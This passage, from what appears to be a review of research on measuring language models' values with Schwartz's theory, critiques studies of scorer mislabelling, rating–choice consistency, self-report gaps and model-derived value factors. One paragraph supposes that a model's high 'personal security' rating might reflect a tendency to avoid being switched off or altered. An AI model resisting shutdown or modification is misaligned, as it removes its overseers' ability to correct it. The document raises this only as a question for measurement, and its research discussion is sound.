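*Value Portrait* checked labels of this kind against people's PVQ scores. For 20 items from FULCRA, 40 people rated how likely they would be to reply as a speaker in the dialogue did. Their ratings correlated with their scores on the labelled value for only two items. For ValueNet, another dataset of texts labelled with values, only one of 20 items matched. For example, ValueNet labels an item about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime as universalism, but people who said they would do this tended to score lower on universalism.

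The researchers conclude that the labels probably reflect stereotypes, but this doesn't follow for every item. A reply that tells someone to help an injured child clearly expresses benevolence, but if almost everyone would say the same, people's ratings of it will hardly correlate with their benevolence scores. The correlation depends on differences in how much people agree with a reply, so it can be weak even when the label correctly describes the value the reply supports. The sample was also small, and two matches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 32%.

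### Which values models confuse

A scorer can also confuse one value with another. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of the ten values each short Russian text expressed most clearly, and for a second and third choice. There were 1,000 texts, 100 for each value. The main analysis covered 20 instruction-tuned models.

On average, the models' first choice matched the reference label for 68.3% of the texts, and one of their three choices matched for 89.2%. Gemma 4 26B did best, with 85.9% on the first choice. Of the errors, 50.9% were between neighbouring values on the circle, compared with the 24.4% expected if errors were random apart from each model's preference for certain labels.

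Many errors went mainly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models chose | Share of texts | Share for the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

In the texts that most often caused the first error, the models treated concern for all people as care for particular people. One-way errors like this are especially harmful to a value profile because they don't cancel out. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers, of which 50 express universalism and 50 benevolence. The average model in the study recognised 47.5% of universalism texts and 81.8% of benevolence texts. If it made the same errors here, it would count

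universalism: 50 × 0.475 + 50 × 0.029 ≈ 25

benevolence: 50 × 0.818 + 50 × 0.295 ≈ 56

and label the remaining 19 answers with other values. The chatbot would seem to favour benevolence by more than two to one, although its answers were evenly balanced.

Combining the values into four higher-order regions raised accuracy to 82.0%, but the models still overestimated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and underestimated conservation by 3.0. In more than half of the errors, the model chose a value from a different region, for example by labeling a text about protection as being about power.

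No single correction would work for every scorer, so researchers would have to measure each scorer's errors separately and then adjust the profiles it produced. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, far more than the average model. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than unrelated models.

The error rates may be higher on ordinary text, because the test texts were ones that two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1 mini, had labelled the same way. The models agreed on only about a third of the texts they both labelled, and Chetvergov and colleagues selected from that third, preferring texts with the highest scores. Twelve people then checked the selected texts, two per text. At least one of the two people chose the reference label for 95.0% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%. Some texts may express more than one value, so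 not every mismatch with the reference label is a mistake by the model being tested.

The prompt also listed the ten values without defining them, while the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. Models might confuse universalism and benevolence less often if the prompt explained that universalism concerns everyone and benevolence concerns people close to us. The study did not test this or include texts in other languages.

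### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) studied the values that its model Claude expressed in real conversations with users rather than in invented scenarios. But it grouped the values into a taxonomy built from those conversations, so the results can't be read as scores on Schwartz's ten or nineteen values.

To make the categories comparable with Schwartz's, researchers would have to score the conversations again using his definitions. Relabelling the categories wouldn't be enough, because a value such as clarity has no obvious place on Schwartz's circle. An answer may be clear because the user wants to act independently, because a mistake would be dangerous, or just because clear writing is part of the task.

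How often a value appears also depends on what users ask about. In the companion-chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, a conversation about visiting a rodeo brought up stimulation and tradition, while one about a participant's guilt over a PhD brought up achievement and self-direction. These were the users' values, but the topic also affects which values appear in a model's answers. A model that mostly helps with office work will have more chances to express achievement than tradition, even if it would support tradition whenever the two conflicted. A PVQ profile avoids this problem because every respondent rates the same portraits.

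A fair comparison would need people to answer the same requests as the model. Researchers could take a sample of real requests and have both people and a model write answers. A scorer with known error rates, who isn't told who wrote each answer, could then judge which of Schwartz's values it supported. If the model's answers supported universalism more often than people's did, the users' choice of topics could not explain the difference.

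## Whether ratings predict choices and actions

A model's benevolence score would be useful if models with higher scores also made kinder choices. People are the natural comparison, and their ratings predict their behavior only moderately well.

### The link in people

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, ran three studies of common, recurrent behaviours and found that some values relate to behaviour more strongly than others. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

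Social pressure may explain part of this. Most people help a friend who asks and follow the rules at work, however much they value benevolence or conformity, so their ratings of those values predict little about whether they will do so. Nobody has to take up a new sport, so those who do are more likely to value stimulation. A high benevolence score, one of the most common results for models, might therefore predict little about a model's behavior even if models worked exactly as people do.

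Values are also broad, while an act is particular and can serve several values at once. Measurement error weakens the link further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If both reliabilities are .60, a true correlation of .50 appears as .30.

Questions about a specific behaviour predict that behaviour better than questions about broad traits do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites human research in which the intention to do a particular thing correlated with doing it at about .47, while correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceeded .20. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .47 means that someone with an above-average intention to do something has about a 66% chance of doing it more than average. With a correlation of .20, someone with an above-average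 trait score has about a 56% chance.

### Ratings, choices and free answers in the same situations

STONIC, from August 2026, is the fullest test of whether models' ratings predict their choices. Chetvergov and colleagues took 5,144 situations from four existing collections, which cover requests for advice, everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts over the use of AI. The 104 situations from Value Portrait had five prepared responses each, and the rest had two.

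The researchers tested 35 configurations of open models. A configuration is one model with fixed settings. Twenty were instruction-tuned and 15 were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Each configuration did four tasks at temperature zero:

| Task | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Rating | Read one prepared response at a time and rated how similar it was to its own thoughts, on a six-point scale |
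| Choice | Chose between two prepared responses, with each pair shown in both orders |
| Free answer | Wrote what should be done and why, without seeing the prepared responses |
| Own answer | Chose between its own free answer and each prepared response, in both orders |

The researchers could compare ratings with choices in 17 configurations. On the study's scale, where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect prediction, all 17 scored above 0 on each of the four collections. Ten passed every check. Their median score was 0.228, which means that choices matched ratings about 73% of the time, counting pairs with equal ratings as half a match. Their scores ranged from 0.174 for AVIBE to 0.357 for Qwen3.6 27B.

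A model that never gives two responses the same rating but chooses the lower-rated one 27% of the time would score 0.228. So would a model that never chooses a lower-rated response but gives equal ratings to 54% of pairs. Ties are likely on a six-point scale, especially when all the responses are reasonable advice, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the coarse scale. Ties may also be why the median score was lowest for Value Portrait, at 0.120, compared with 0.222 to 0.237 for the other collections.

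No people did these tasks, so nobody knows whether 73% is high or low by human standards.

### Why missing answers don't show inconsistency

Eighteen configurations gave too few usable answers for a score, often because they did not reply in the exact format the test required, so this result does not show ten consistent models and 25 inconsistent ones. Fourteen of the eighteen were base models, which developers have not trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned Mistral Nemo gave a valid choice every time but a valid rating only 4.6% of the time, which left very few ratings to compare with its choices. Phi-3 Medium gave no valid ratings or choices, but all its free answers were usable.

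The remaining seven configurations scored from 0.084 to 0.201. Their scores were positive and statistically significant in every collection, so the only check they can have failed is the coverage check, which requires valid answers to at least 80% of the items in each collection.

If researchers counted missing answers as neutral, formatting errors would look like inconsistency. If a model's choices always matched its ratings but half of its answers were unreadable, its score would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Leaving missing answers out could overstate consistency, because a model may fail to answer the hardest dilemmas, where its ratings might predict its choices worst. The finding applies to models that follow instructions well, and all ten that passed were instruction-tuned.

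### Option order and a model's own answers

The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second. Ministral 8B had the strongest bias, choosing the first option 65.7% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that ignored order would choose the first option exactly half the time. Ministral 8B must therefore have picked whichever response came first both times in at least 31% of pairs. Showing each pair only once would have made these look like choices between values.

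All 17 configurations with enough data for the last task preferred their own earlier answers. A comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prepared response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was 0.790.

This is the strongest effect in the study, but it doesn't show that the models have stable values. A model writes its own answer for the situation and gives reasons, while many of the prepared responses only name an action, so the model may just be choosing the better answer. Researchers could check this by offering it another model's answer of similar length and quality.

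### Value profiles and the scorers behind them

Chetvergov and colleagues also used a scorer to label the prepared responses and free answers with Schwartz's ten values. They could then compare the order of the values across tasks:

| Tasks compared | Median rank correlation | Range | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | .73 | −.38 to .95 | 14 of 17 |
| Rating and free answer | .43 | −.48 to .66 | 14 of 18 |
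| Choice and free answer | .50 | .13 to .70 | 23 of 23 |
| 40-item PVQ and free answer | .04 | −.18 to .46 | 8 of 14 |

With only ten values, the correlation for a single model has to reach about .65 to be significant. A typical model's free answers could therefore be unrelated to its ratings, but this is less likely because the correlation was positive in 14 of the 18 models.

Labelling errors may explain part of the drop from .73 to .43. The profiles for ratings and choices use the same labels for the same prepared responses, so a wrong label distorts both in the same way. Free answers have to be labelled separately, which introduces new errors.

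The average order of some values changed greatly between tasks:

| Value | PVQ | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Universalism ranked ninth in free answers because the scorer found it in only 4.5% of them, though it rated nearly all of those as supporting universalism. Language models often label universalism as benevolence, so the low rank may result from mislabeling by the scorer. The top value in free answers also depended on the type of situation, with security first for the AI dilemmas and conformity first for the everyday ones.

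The researchers tested five scoring methods on the same free answers. ValueLlama detected no value in almost half of them, while FULCRA detected several values in 95.7%. Universalism ranked among the bottom two values with one method and first with another. With one method as the reference, the other four agreed with it on a text's main value in 31% to 82% of cases. Some disagreement is expected because two of the methods score whether a text supports or opposes a value, while the other three only detect whether the value is present.

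The human labels were not a clear standard either, because the three annotators who labelled each of 200 answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about .4. FULCRA came closest to the annotators' majority label, but the researchers could compare it on only 91 of the answers.

No configuration had enough scored text in all four collections to pass the study's checks, so the results don't show whether ratings and free answers express the same values.

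In a situation involving divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but chose a different response over it whichever of the two came first. Its rating and its choice were therefore inconsistent. In its free answer, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan. This doesn't contradict its choice, because a free answer can include advice that was not among the options.

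### Advice questions answered by models and people

STONIC doesn't compare models with people, but Huang and colleagues gave the same tests to ten models and to people in the United States. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote one action for each of the ten values, and the researchers used these actions to make 15,000 four-option questions. Of the 55 people who took part, 47 passed the attention checks. They completed the 40-item PVQ and then about 110 of the questions.

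PVQ scores correlated with choices at .32 for models and .41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting that models share with humans. But each correlation is based on only ten pairs of numbers, one pair for each value, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .41 runs from about −.30 to .83. The study therefore can't show that the link is weak or that it is stronger in people.

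These correlations also use average profiles, which can hide a perfect link between individuals' values and their choices. In this invented example, the choice columns give the share of all choices that went to each value:

| | Benevolence score | Benevolence choices | Power score | Power choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +1.0 | 15% | −1.5 | 20% |
| Ben | +0.5 | 5% | −0.5 | 30% |
| Average | +0.75 | 10% | −1.0 | 25% |

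On average, Ada and Ben rate benevolence far above power but choose power more often. Yet Ada values benevolence more than Ben does and chooses it more often than Ben, who values power more and chooses it more often than Ada. They may choose power more often on average only because the power options contained better advice.

The options could have had this effect in the real study. In one question, a mother was upset that her three-year-old's father planned to take the child to his new partner's house, where there would be a bouncy castle. One option was to remind him of the family traditions they had agreed to uphold. Even someone who values tradition highly might find that an odd reply. The average choices of people and models correlated at .99, as one would expect if some options were better advice than others.

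Huang and colleagues also report that the models' choices correlated with one another at .99 or higher, while people's correlations ranged from −.79 to .98. Some of the human variation is noise. Each value appeared about 43 times in a person's questionnaire, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, but thousands of times for most models. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time.

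In another experiment, four models had to pick the option that best expressed a given value, and on average they chose correctly 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when the prompt told them to answer as a person who strongly held that value, with the largest drop, 6.6%, for Gemini on achievement. The researchers call this role-play resistance. The drop could also be realistic, because a person who values achievement highly would not choose the most ambitious option in every situation.

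### When a gap depends on the score

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health or religion, to make 132 scenarios. In each scenario, they asked seven models to agree or disagree with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, and then to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For health in Nigeria, GPT-4o mini answered that it disagreed with social power but chose the action that expressed it.

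The study measured agreement between statements and choices with an F1 score. It used ValueCompass's coding, so the score reflects how much the values a model rejected in its statements overlapped with those it rejected in its choices. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at 0.179.

As in ValueCompass, these figures make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o mini's statements and choices disagreed in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, so they matched 84.5% of the time.

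Several models had lower scores for African and Asian countries than for Europe and North America. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. But F1 also falls when a model rejects fewer values. Suppose a model's statements and choices disagree on 9 of 56 values in each of two countries. If it rejects 10 other values both times in one country and 5 in the other, its F1 scores are

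2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 9) = 0.69

2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 9) = 0.53

although the match is 84% in both. To show that models are less consistent about Uganda, the researchers would need to compare the share of matches.

Errors in the actions could also explain some of the gap. A language model wrote them, and people with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct. Shen and colleagues cite research on gaps between people's values and actions, but their main comparison is between models, so it doesn't show whether people would be more consistent on the same items.

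### Self-reports about other traits

Three studies from 2026 compare self-reports with less restricted behaviour. They measure personality, intentions or answering habits rather than Schwartz's values, so their numbers can't replace PVQ results, but they help show when self-reports are likely to fail.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested whether earlier self-reports failed to predict behavior because the questionnaires were written for people. Its new questionnaire measures five traits by asking about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models also wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, which human and model judges rated on the same traits.

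| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |

On average, models' self-reports correlated at only .09 with people's ratings. The result for guardedness is the most informative, because people and judges agreed most about which models were guarded, yet the models' self-reports did not match those ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

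The choice of judge can change how accurate self-reports appear. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, models' self-reports correlated .53 with model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings of the same models. Checking against model judges alone would have made the self-reports look accurate. The human averages are noisier because people rated only 300 of the answers, while the judges rated all 2,500, but correcting for this raises the correlation only to .26. The difference between .53 and .18 is significant (p = .04), but this is a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, and 25 models are too few for a firm conclusion.

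In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, eleven models answered either questions about a specific behaviour or Big Five questions, then did a task in either the same conversation or a new one. The correlations below are for the questions about a specific behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and updating confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Going along with other people's opinions | .47 | −.07 |
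| Taking risks in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in an association test | −.59 | −.66 |

In the same conversation, even the Big Five traits that correlated most strongly with behaviour reached no more than .07 on the first three tasks. So changing only the type of question made a large difference.

Having the questionnaire in the same conversation mattered most for going along with others. Asking a model about a way of behaving can lead it to adopt that behaviour, even if nobody tells it to. Without the questionnaire in the conversation, the models' self-reports changed little, but their behaviour changed completely. In the stereotype test, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias in both kinds of session, so a stable link between self-report and behaviour does not always mean that the self-report is accurate.

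Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, studied empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote questionnaire statements as general rules for giving advice, then turned each rule into dilemmas with two possible actions, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. Three people checked each dilemma, and 2,262 remained. Twenty-five models gave advice in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the two actions. Ten people also chose an action for each dilemma.

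To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that obviously correct answers would not drive the result. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a cautious adviser may recommend acting quickly in a set of close calls, and there is no reason to equate the midpoint of a rating scale with choosing the impulsive action in half of these dilemmas. Comparing how the models rank on each measure avoids this problem, but self-reports often failed to predict the models' ranking on advice too.

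Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the models' advice with people's choices but did not compare people's self-reports with those choices. Their study therefore doesn't show whether people predict their own advice better than models predict theirs.

### What explains the disagreements

The studies differ in what they asked models about themselves, what they counted as behaviour and what their statistics compared.

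| Study | Self-report about | Behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Each prepared response | Choice between the same responses | Pairs of responses, within a model |
| Huang and colleagues | General goals | Choice among four actions | Ten values, using averages |
| Shen and colleagues | A value in a country and topic | Choice between two actions | Values, within a model |
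| *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* | Specific intentions or broad traits | Decisions in four tasks | Runs of one model |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* | General habits of answering | Written answers | 25 models |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | General rules for advice | Written advice | 25 models |

In the first three studies, "action" means only a stated choice with no consequences. The same was true of the medical dilemmas that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used. Written advice is closer to what a chatbot does for its users, and a long answer is itself verbose behaviour, but recommending that someone share money is different from sharing it.

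Whether ratings predict behaviour depends more on how closely the question matches the behaviour than on anything else. Ratings predicted choices in STONIC, where both concerned the same responses in the same situation. General self-reports predicted behaviour poorly, even those written for chatbots, so replacing human questionnaires is not enough. The only study that varied the questions while keeping the conversation and task the same also found that specific questions predicted behaviour much better than general ones. People's intentions likewise predict their behaviour better than their broad traits do.

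The session explains the collapse on going along with others, but it can't be the whole explanation, because STONIC collected ratings and choices in separate requests. Judges are needed only when researchers have to interpret free text, so they can't explain weak links between ratings and choices in tasks with fixed options.

Some of the weak results may also be due to how similar the models are. In Huang and colleagues' study, the PVQ profiles of all the models except Gemini correlated with each other above .85. When respondents barely differ, even an accurate questionnaire can't predict much about who will act differently. Comparing situations within one model, as STONIC does, avoids this problem.

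The PVQ asks about broad goals, so it would probably predict a model's particular choices poorly even if the model had stable preferences. A proper test would require people and models to complete the PVQ, rate the same responses and then choose between them. Some of the choices should also use up time or money that the person or model needs to finish a task.

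## Whether models need value categories of their own

A PVQ profile may predict a model's choices poorly because its questions are too general. Another possibility is that Schwartz's categories are the wrong ones for describing a model. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Schwartz derived his values from the needs of living individuals and groups.
2. A language model doesn't eat, age or depend on a family, so it lacks at least some of these needs.
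3. His categories may therefore miss what distinguishes models, or force their answers into places where they don't belong.

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) doubt that human value systems apply to models, whose cognition differs from people's. They found that hedonism and tradition have little relevance to models.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Needs may explain why people came to have certain values, but models learn from what people have written and could pick up the same categories without having the needs. Researchers have to test whether the categories fit models, and the answer may differ from value to value.

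### Hedonism, personal security and face

If a model gives a 6 to a portrait of someone who loves life's pleasures, the rating could mean that the model readily claims to have experiences, that it is imitating a typical person, or that it tends to recommend enjoyment to users.

Models differ greatly in how readily they claim to have experiences. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the main dimension, linked partly to statements about inner life, accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models' questionnaire scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on it and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34. If these two models differed on hedonism, the difference might come from how they describe themselves. The researchers also had the models answer as a typical human, which helps check this because a difference that disappears under that instruction probably concerned self-description.

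A model can tend to recommend enjoyment without enjoying anything. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found hedonism in models' advice, such as the view that art should bring joy rather than financial stress. They also used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to work out which values a chatbot should support. Hedonism got the highest possible target, 1.0, although other researchers had earlier set its target to 0 by hand.

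Personal security is harder to interpret. A high rating could reflect cautious advice to users, or a tendency to avoid being switched off or altered. Only the second would worry a model's developers, but researchers can't tell from the questionnaire which one it is. In one prompt, Ye and colleagues told models to answer as an assistant that wants to be "personally safe and secure", and then asked them for advice. The answers could show caution on a user's behalf, but not what a model would do to protect itself.

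A chatbot's high rating for face might reflect concern for its company's reputation, or just a professional tone. A low rating is ambiguous too, because "not like me at all" can mean that a public image is unimportant to the chatbot or that it has none to protect. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English, and recorded missing answers as well as ratings. The missing answers were spread unevenly, so they gave some information about where self-report stops applying. But they included refusals and unreadable replies, which researchers would have to separate from answers saying that a question doesn't apply.

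### Categories from lists of words

The lexical method derives value categories from words rather than from a theory of needs. It assumes that language has words for the important differences between people. Psychologists collect value words from dictionaries, remove synonyms and rare words, and have people rate themselves or others on the rest. They then use factor analysis to find words whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who score high on "equity" also score high on "empathy" and "teamwork", the three words form a factor. The researchers name the factor afterwards, so the name is an interpretation.

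Biedma and colleagues adapted this method by asking more than 30 models to list their values, using 15 prompts. They varied settings such as temperature to create 525 respondents, and reduced the 43,884 words they collected to 197 value terms. They then looked for words that often appeared together, grouped them by meaning, and had GPT-4 name the groups. This gave three dimensions:

- Competence, with words such as "accuracy", "knowledge" and "helpful";
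- Character, with words such as "empathy", "kindness" and "freedom";
- Integrity, with words such as "fairness", "transparency" and "confidentiality".

A separate analysis of base models, with 183 respondents and 564 distinct words, gave four dimensions that resemble Schwartz's higher-order regions. This result counts against the argument from needs. Like chatbots, base models have no body or family, yet their words fell into roughly human categories. If chatbots really have different categories, their later training is a more likely cause, as Biedma and colleagues themselves suggest.

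The prompts may also have caused some of the difference. Eight of the 15 asked for the model's values as an LLM or language model, and four more asked about the values behind its responses or operation. An accountant asked what she values as an accountant may well list accuracy and confidentiality, even if she also cares about pleasure and tradition. Instruction-tuned models follow such wording more closely than base models do.

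Biedma and colleagues also conclude that models' values don't conflict with one another as Schwartz's do. A list is a poor test of this, because a model can add one value without giving up another. Values that appear together in a list may not be similar, either. Someone who names five values will usually avoid near-synonyms, so "kindness" and "caring" may seldom share a list although the same people value both. When Ye and colleagues matched the collected words to Schwartz's values, the values that appeared together mostly contradicted his circle. They took this as evidence against the method. It could also mean that models depart from the circle, which is what Biedma and colleagues set out to find.

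### Five factors from models' advice

Ye and colleagues measured the values in models' advice instead. They drew value words from four collections of model outputs and kept 123 after removing near-duplicates. They wrote one request for advice for each word and gave all the requests to 33 models. Each model answered under 21 prompts, and each combination of model and prompt counted as one respondent, for a total of 693. They used ValueLlama, the scorer from their earlier work, to classify which values the answers supported or opposed. Principal component analysis then grouped the words into five factors. The table gives each factor's two strongest correlations with Schwartz's values, which the researchers measured in the same respondents.

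| Factor | Words | Highest loadings | Cronbach's alpha | Strongest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | .957 | Benevolence .645, universalism .412 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | .919 | Security −.779, conformity −.715 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism, order, responsibility | .842 | Security .624, conformity .424 |
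| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, proactivity | .761 | Achievement .655, stimulation .310 |
| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, evidence-based, logic | .722 | Universalism .465, hedonism −.272 |

The alphas all pass the usual threshold of .70, partly because the researchers dropped 31 of the 123 words to get clear and reliable factors.

Four of the factors are close to parts of Schwartz's circle. Risk-taking correlates positively with self-direction (.595) and stimulation (.584) and negatively with security and conformity, so it closely follows his contrast between openness to change and conservation. Rule-following is nearly the opposite of risk-taking, and the two correlate at −.55.

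Rationality is the best candidate for something that Schwartz's values miss, since it correlates below .5 with all of them. Ye and colleagues see this as a divergence between models and people, and connect it with models being more rational than people in many situations. But the correlations don't measure how rational a model is, and the study didn't include people, whose answers to the same requests might produce the same factor. Measurement error also lowers the correlations. With an alpha of .722, a true correlation of .55 with universalism would appear as about .47. The ten values together might also predict rationality well, even if no single value does.

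### Where the factors could come from

The resemblance to Schwartz's circle comes partly from the prompts. Nineteen of the 21 were instructions to be an assistant that desires one of his refined values, worded with phrases from Rozen and colleagues' value anchors. Of the other two, one concerned animal welfare and one was a plain instruction to be helpful. Much of the variation between respondents therefore probably came from Schwartz's own list. No prompt targeted rationality, so that factor must come from differences between the models or from side effects of other prompts. For example, the tolerance prompt included an instruction to be open-minded towards ideas, which might raise both universalism and neutrality. Using only the plain prompt would avoid this problem but leave 33 respondents for 123 words.

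The choice of models matters too. Ye and colleagues included only instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, and seven of the 33 were different sizes of Qwen1.5. Developers have since replaced these models. To test whether the profiles held up when the requests changed, the researchers scored 17 models on a second set of prompts, designed to provoke unsafe answers. Each model's two profiles correlated at .87 on average, though one version of Mistral 7B reached only .186. Most models' scores on the five factors were therefore stable, but a new analysis with other models or prompts might not find the same five factors.

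The scorer could also have created some of the structure. If ValueLlama treats "equity" and "equality" as almost the same thing, their scores will correlate no matter who wrote the text. Ye and colleagues could check this by scoring people's answers to the same requests, or by repeating the analysis with another scorer. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that Ye and colleagues' earlier scoring method largely reproduced Schwartz's circle from models' free text, so the structure researchers find may depend on which words they give the scorer.

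*Values in the Wild* (2025), which derived its categories from Claude's real conversations, has a similar problem with its scoring instructions. The scoring model was told to include cases where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. A category may therefore reflect what users wanted as well as what Claude favours when it has a choice.

### Whether the new factors predict more

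Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's four higher-order regions and his ten values in three tests. They measured how well each system explained the correlations between value words, how often it identified the safer of two models, and how well a model behaved after they trained it towards a target profile. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

| Test | Schwartz's four regions | Schwartz's ten values | Five factors |
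|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the correlations (CFI) | .56 | .23 | .68 |
| Identifying the safer model | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 | 87% ± 9 |
| Harmlessness after training | – | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Helpfulness after training | – | 2.13 | 2.16 |

None of the three systems reaches a CFI of .90, the usual minimum for a good fit. On RMSEA, another fit index, where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse (.12) than the two versions of Schwartz's system (.10 and .11). The comparison also gives the new factors an advantage. Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the data and tested them on the other half, but both halves came from the same collection of models and prompts. They had also dropped words that didn't suit their factors. For Schwartz's system, software assigned every word to the value with the most similar meaning, so even "punctuality" was placed under one of his values.

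The safety result is more useful, but it doesn't show that values predict later behaviour, because the researchers measured the values from answers to the safety benchmark's own prompts. A model that refuses to help with a crime will tend to look both safe and rule-following, since both scores describe the same kind of answer. To test prediction, researchers would need to measure values in ordinary advice and then see whether they predict answers to safety prompts. The differences in accuracy are also smaller than the reported variation. After training, the differences were 0.14 for harmlessness and 0.03 for helpfulness, with no margin of error reported for either.

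Ye and colleagues provide some evidence on how much Schwartz's values leave out. They scored 512 real conversations, chosen from types likely to involve values, and found at least one of his ten values in 93% of them. That is high coverage for ten categories, but the scorer also found an average of 47.6 of the 123 new values in each conversation, which suggests that it detects values rather easily.

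No one seems to have published a replication of Biedma and colleagues' three dimensions or Ye and colleagues' five factors. Later work with other materials has produced different dimensions. The five traits in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* aren't values, so they don't contradict the earlier results, but they show how much the dimensions depend on what researchers ask.

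### What a comparison with people needs

To say that a model cares less about power than people do, researchers need to measure how much people care about power. The main reason to keep Schwartz's categories is that they come with human data from many countries, while nobody has published human scores for competence or rationality as these studies define them. Researchers can still add detail to this common framework, as Zheng and colleagues did when they also labelled their moral statements using two theories of morality.

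A human taxonomy can reveal a difference between models and people without describing everything about a model. If a model's advice favored security over stimulation far more often than people's advice did, that would be worth knowing even if the model also had tendencies that Schwartz never described. The comparison still requires measurement invariance, which human data alone doesn't establish.

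Some evidence suggests that Schwartz's categories at least fit how models represent values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity for each of his ten values. Each direction was based on what the model's activity had in common when it expressed the value unprompted and when a prompt requested it. On a map of these directions, values from the same higher-order region clustered together. But the study started from Schwartz's ten values, so it couldn't have found any others. The map may also reflect what the model has learned about the meaning of value words, rather than its own priorities.

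Categories derived from models could become comparable too. Researchers would have to give people the same 123 requests for advice and score their answers in the same way. Until then, the two kinds of taxonomy suit different questions:

| Research question | Suitable categories |
|---|---|
| Does a model rank values as people do? | Schwartz's, with the same task for both |
| Does a simulated population resemble a real one? | Schwartz's, because the real population has scores |
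| How do chatbots differ from one another in their advice? | Derived from models, and tested on new models |
| Does later training change how a model's values are organised? | Derived separately before and after training |
| Do Schwartz's values miss something important? | Both, applied to the same answers |

To test whether models need a value category of their own, researchers could predict models' choices in new situations from Schwartz's ten values, then add rationality and see whether the predictions improve. If they do, running the same test on people would show whether Schwartz's values miss something only about models or about people as well.
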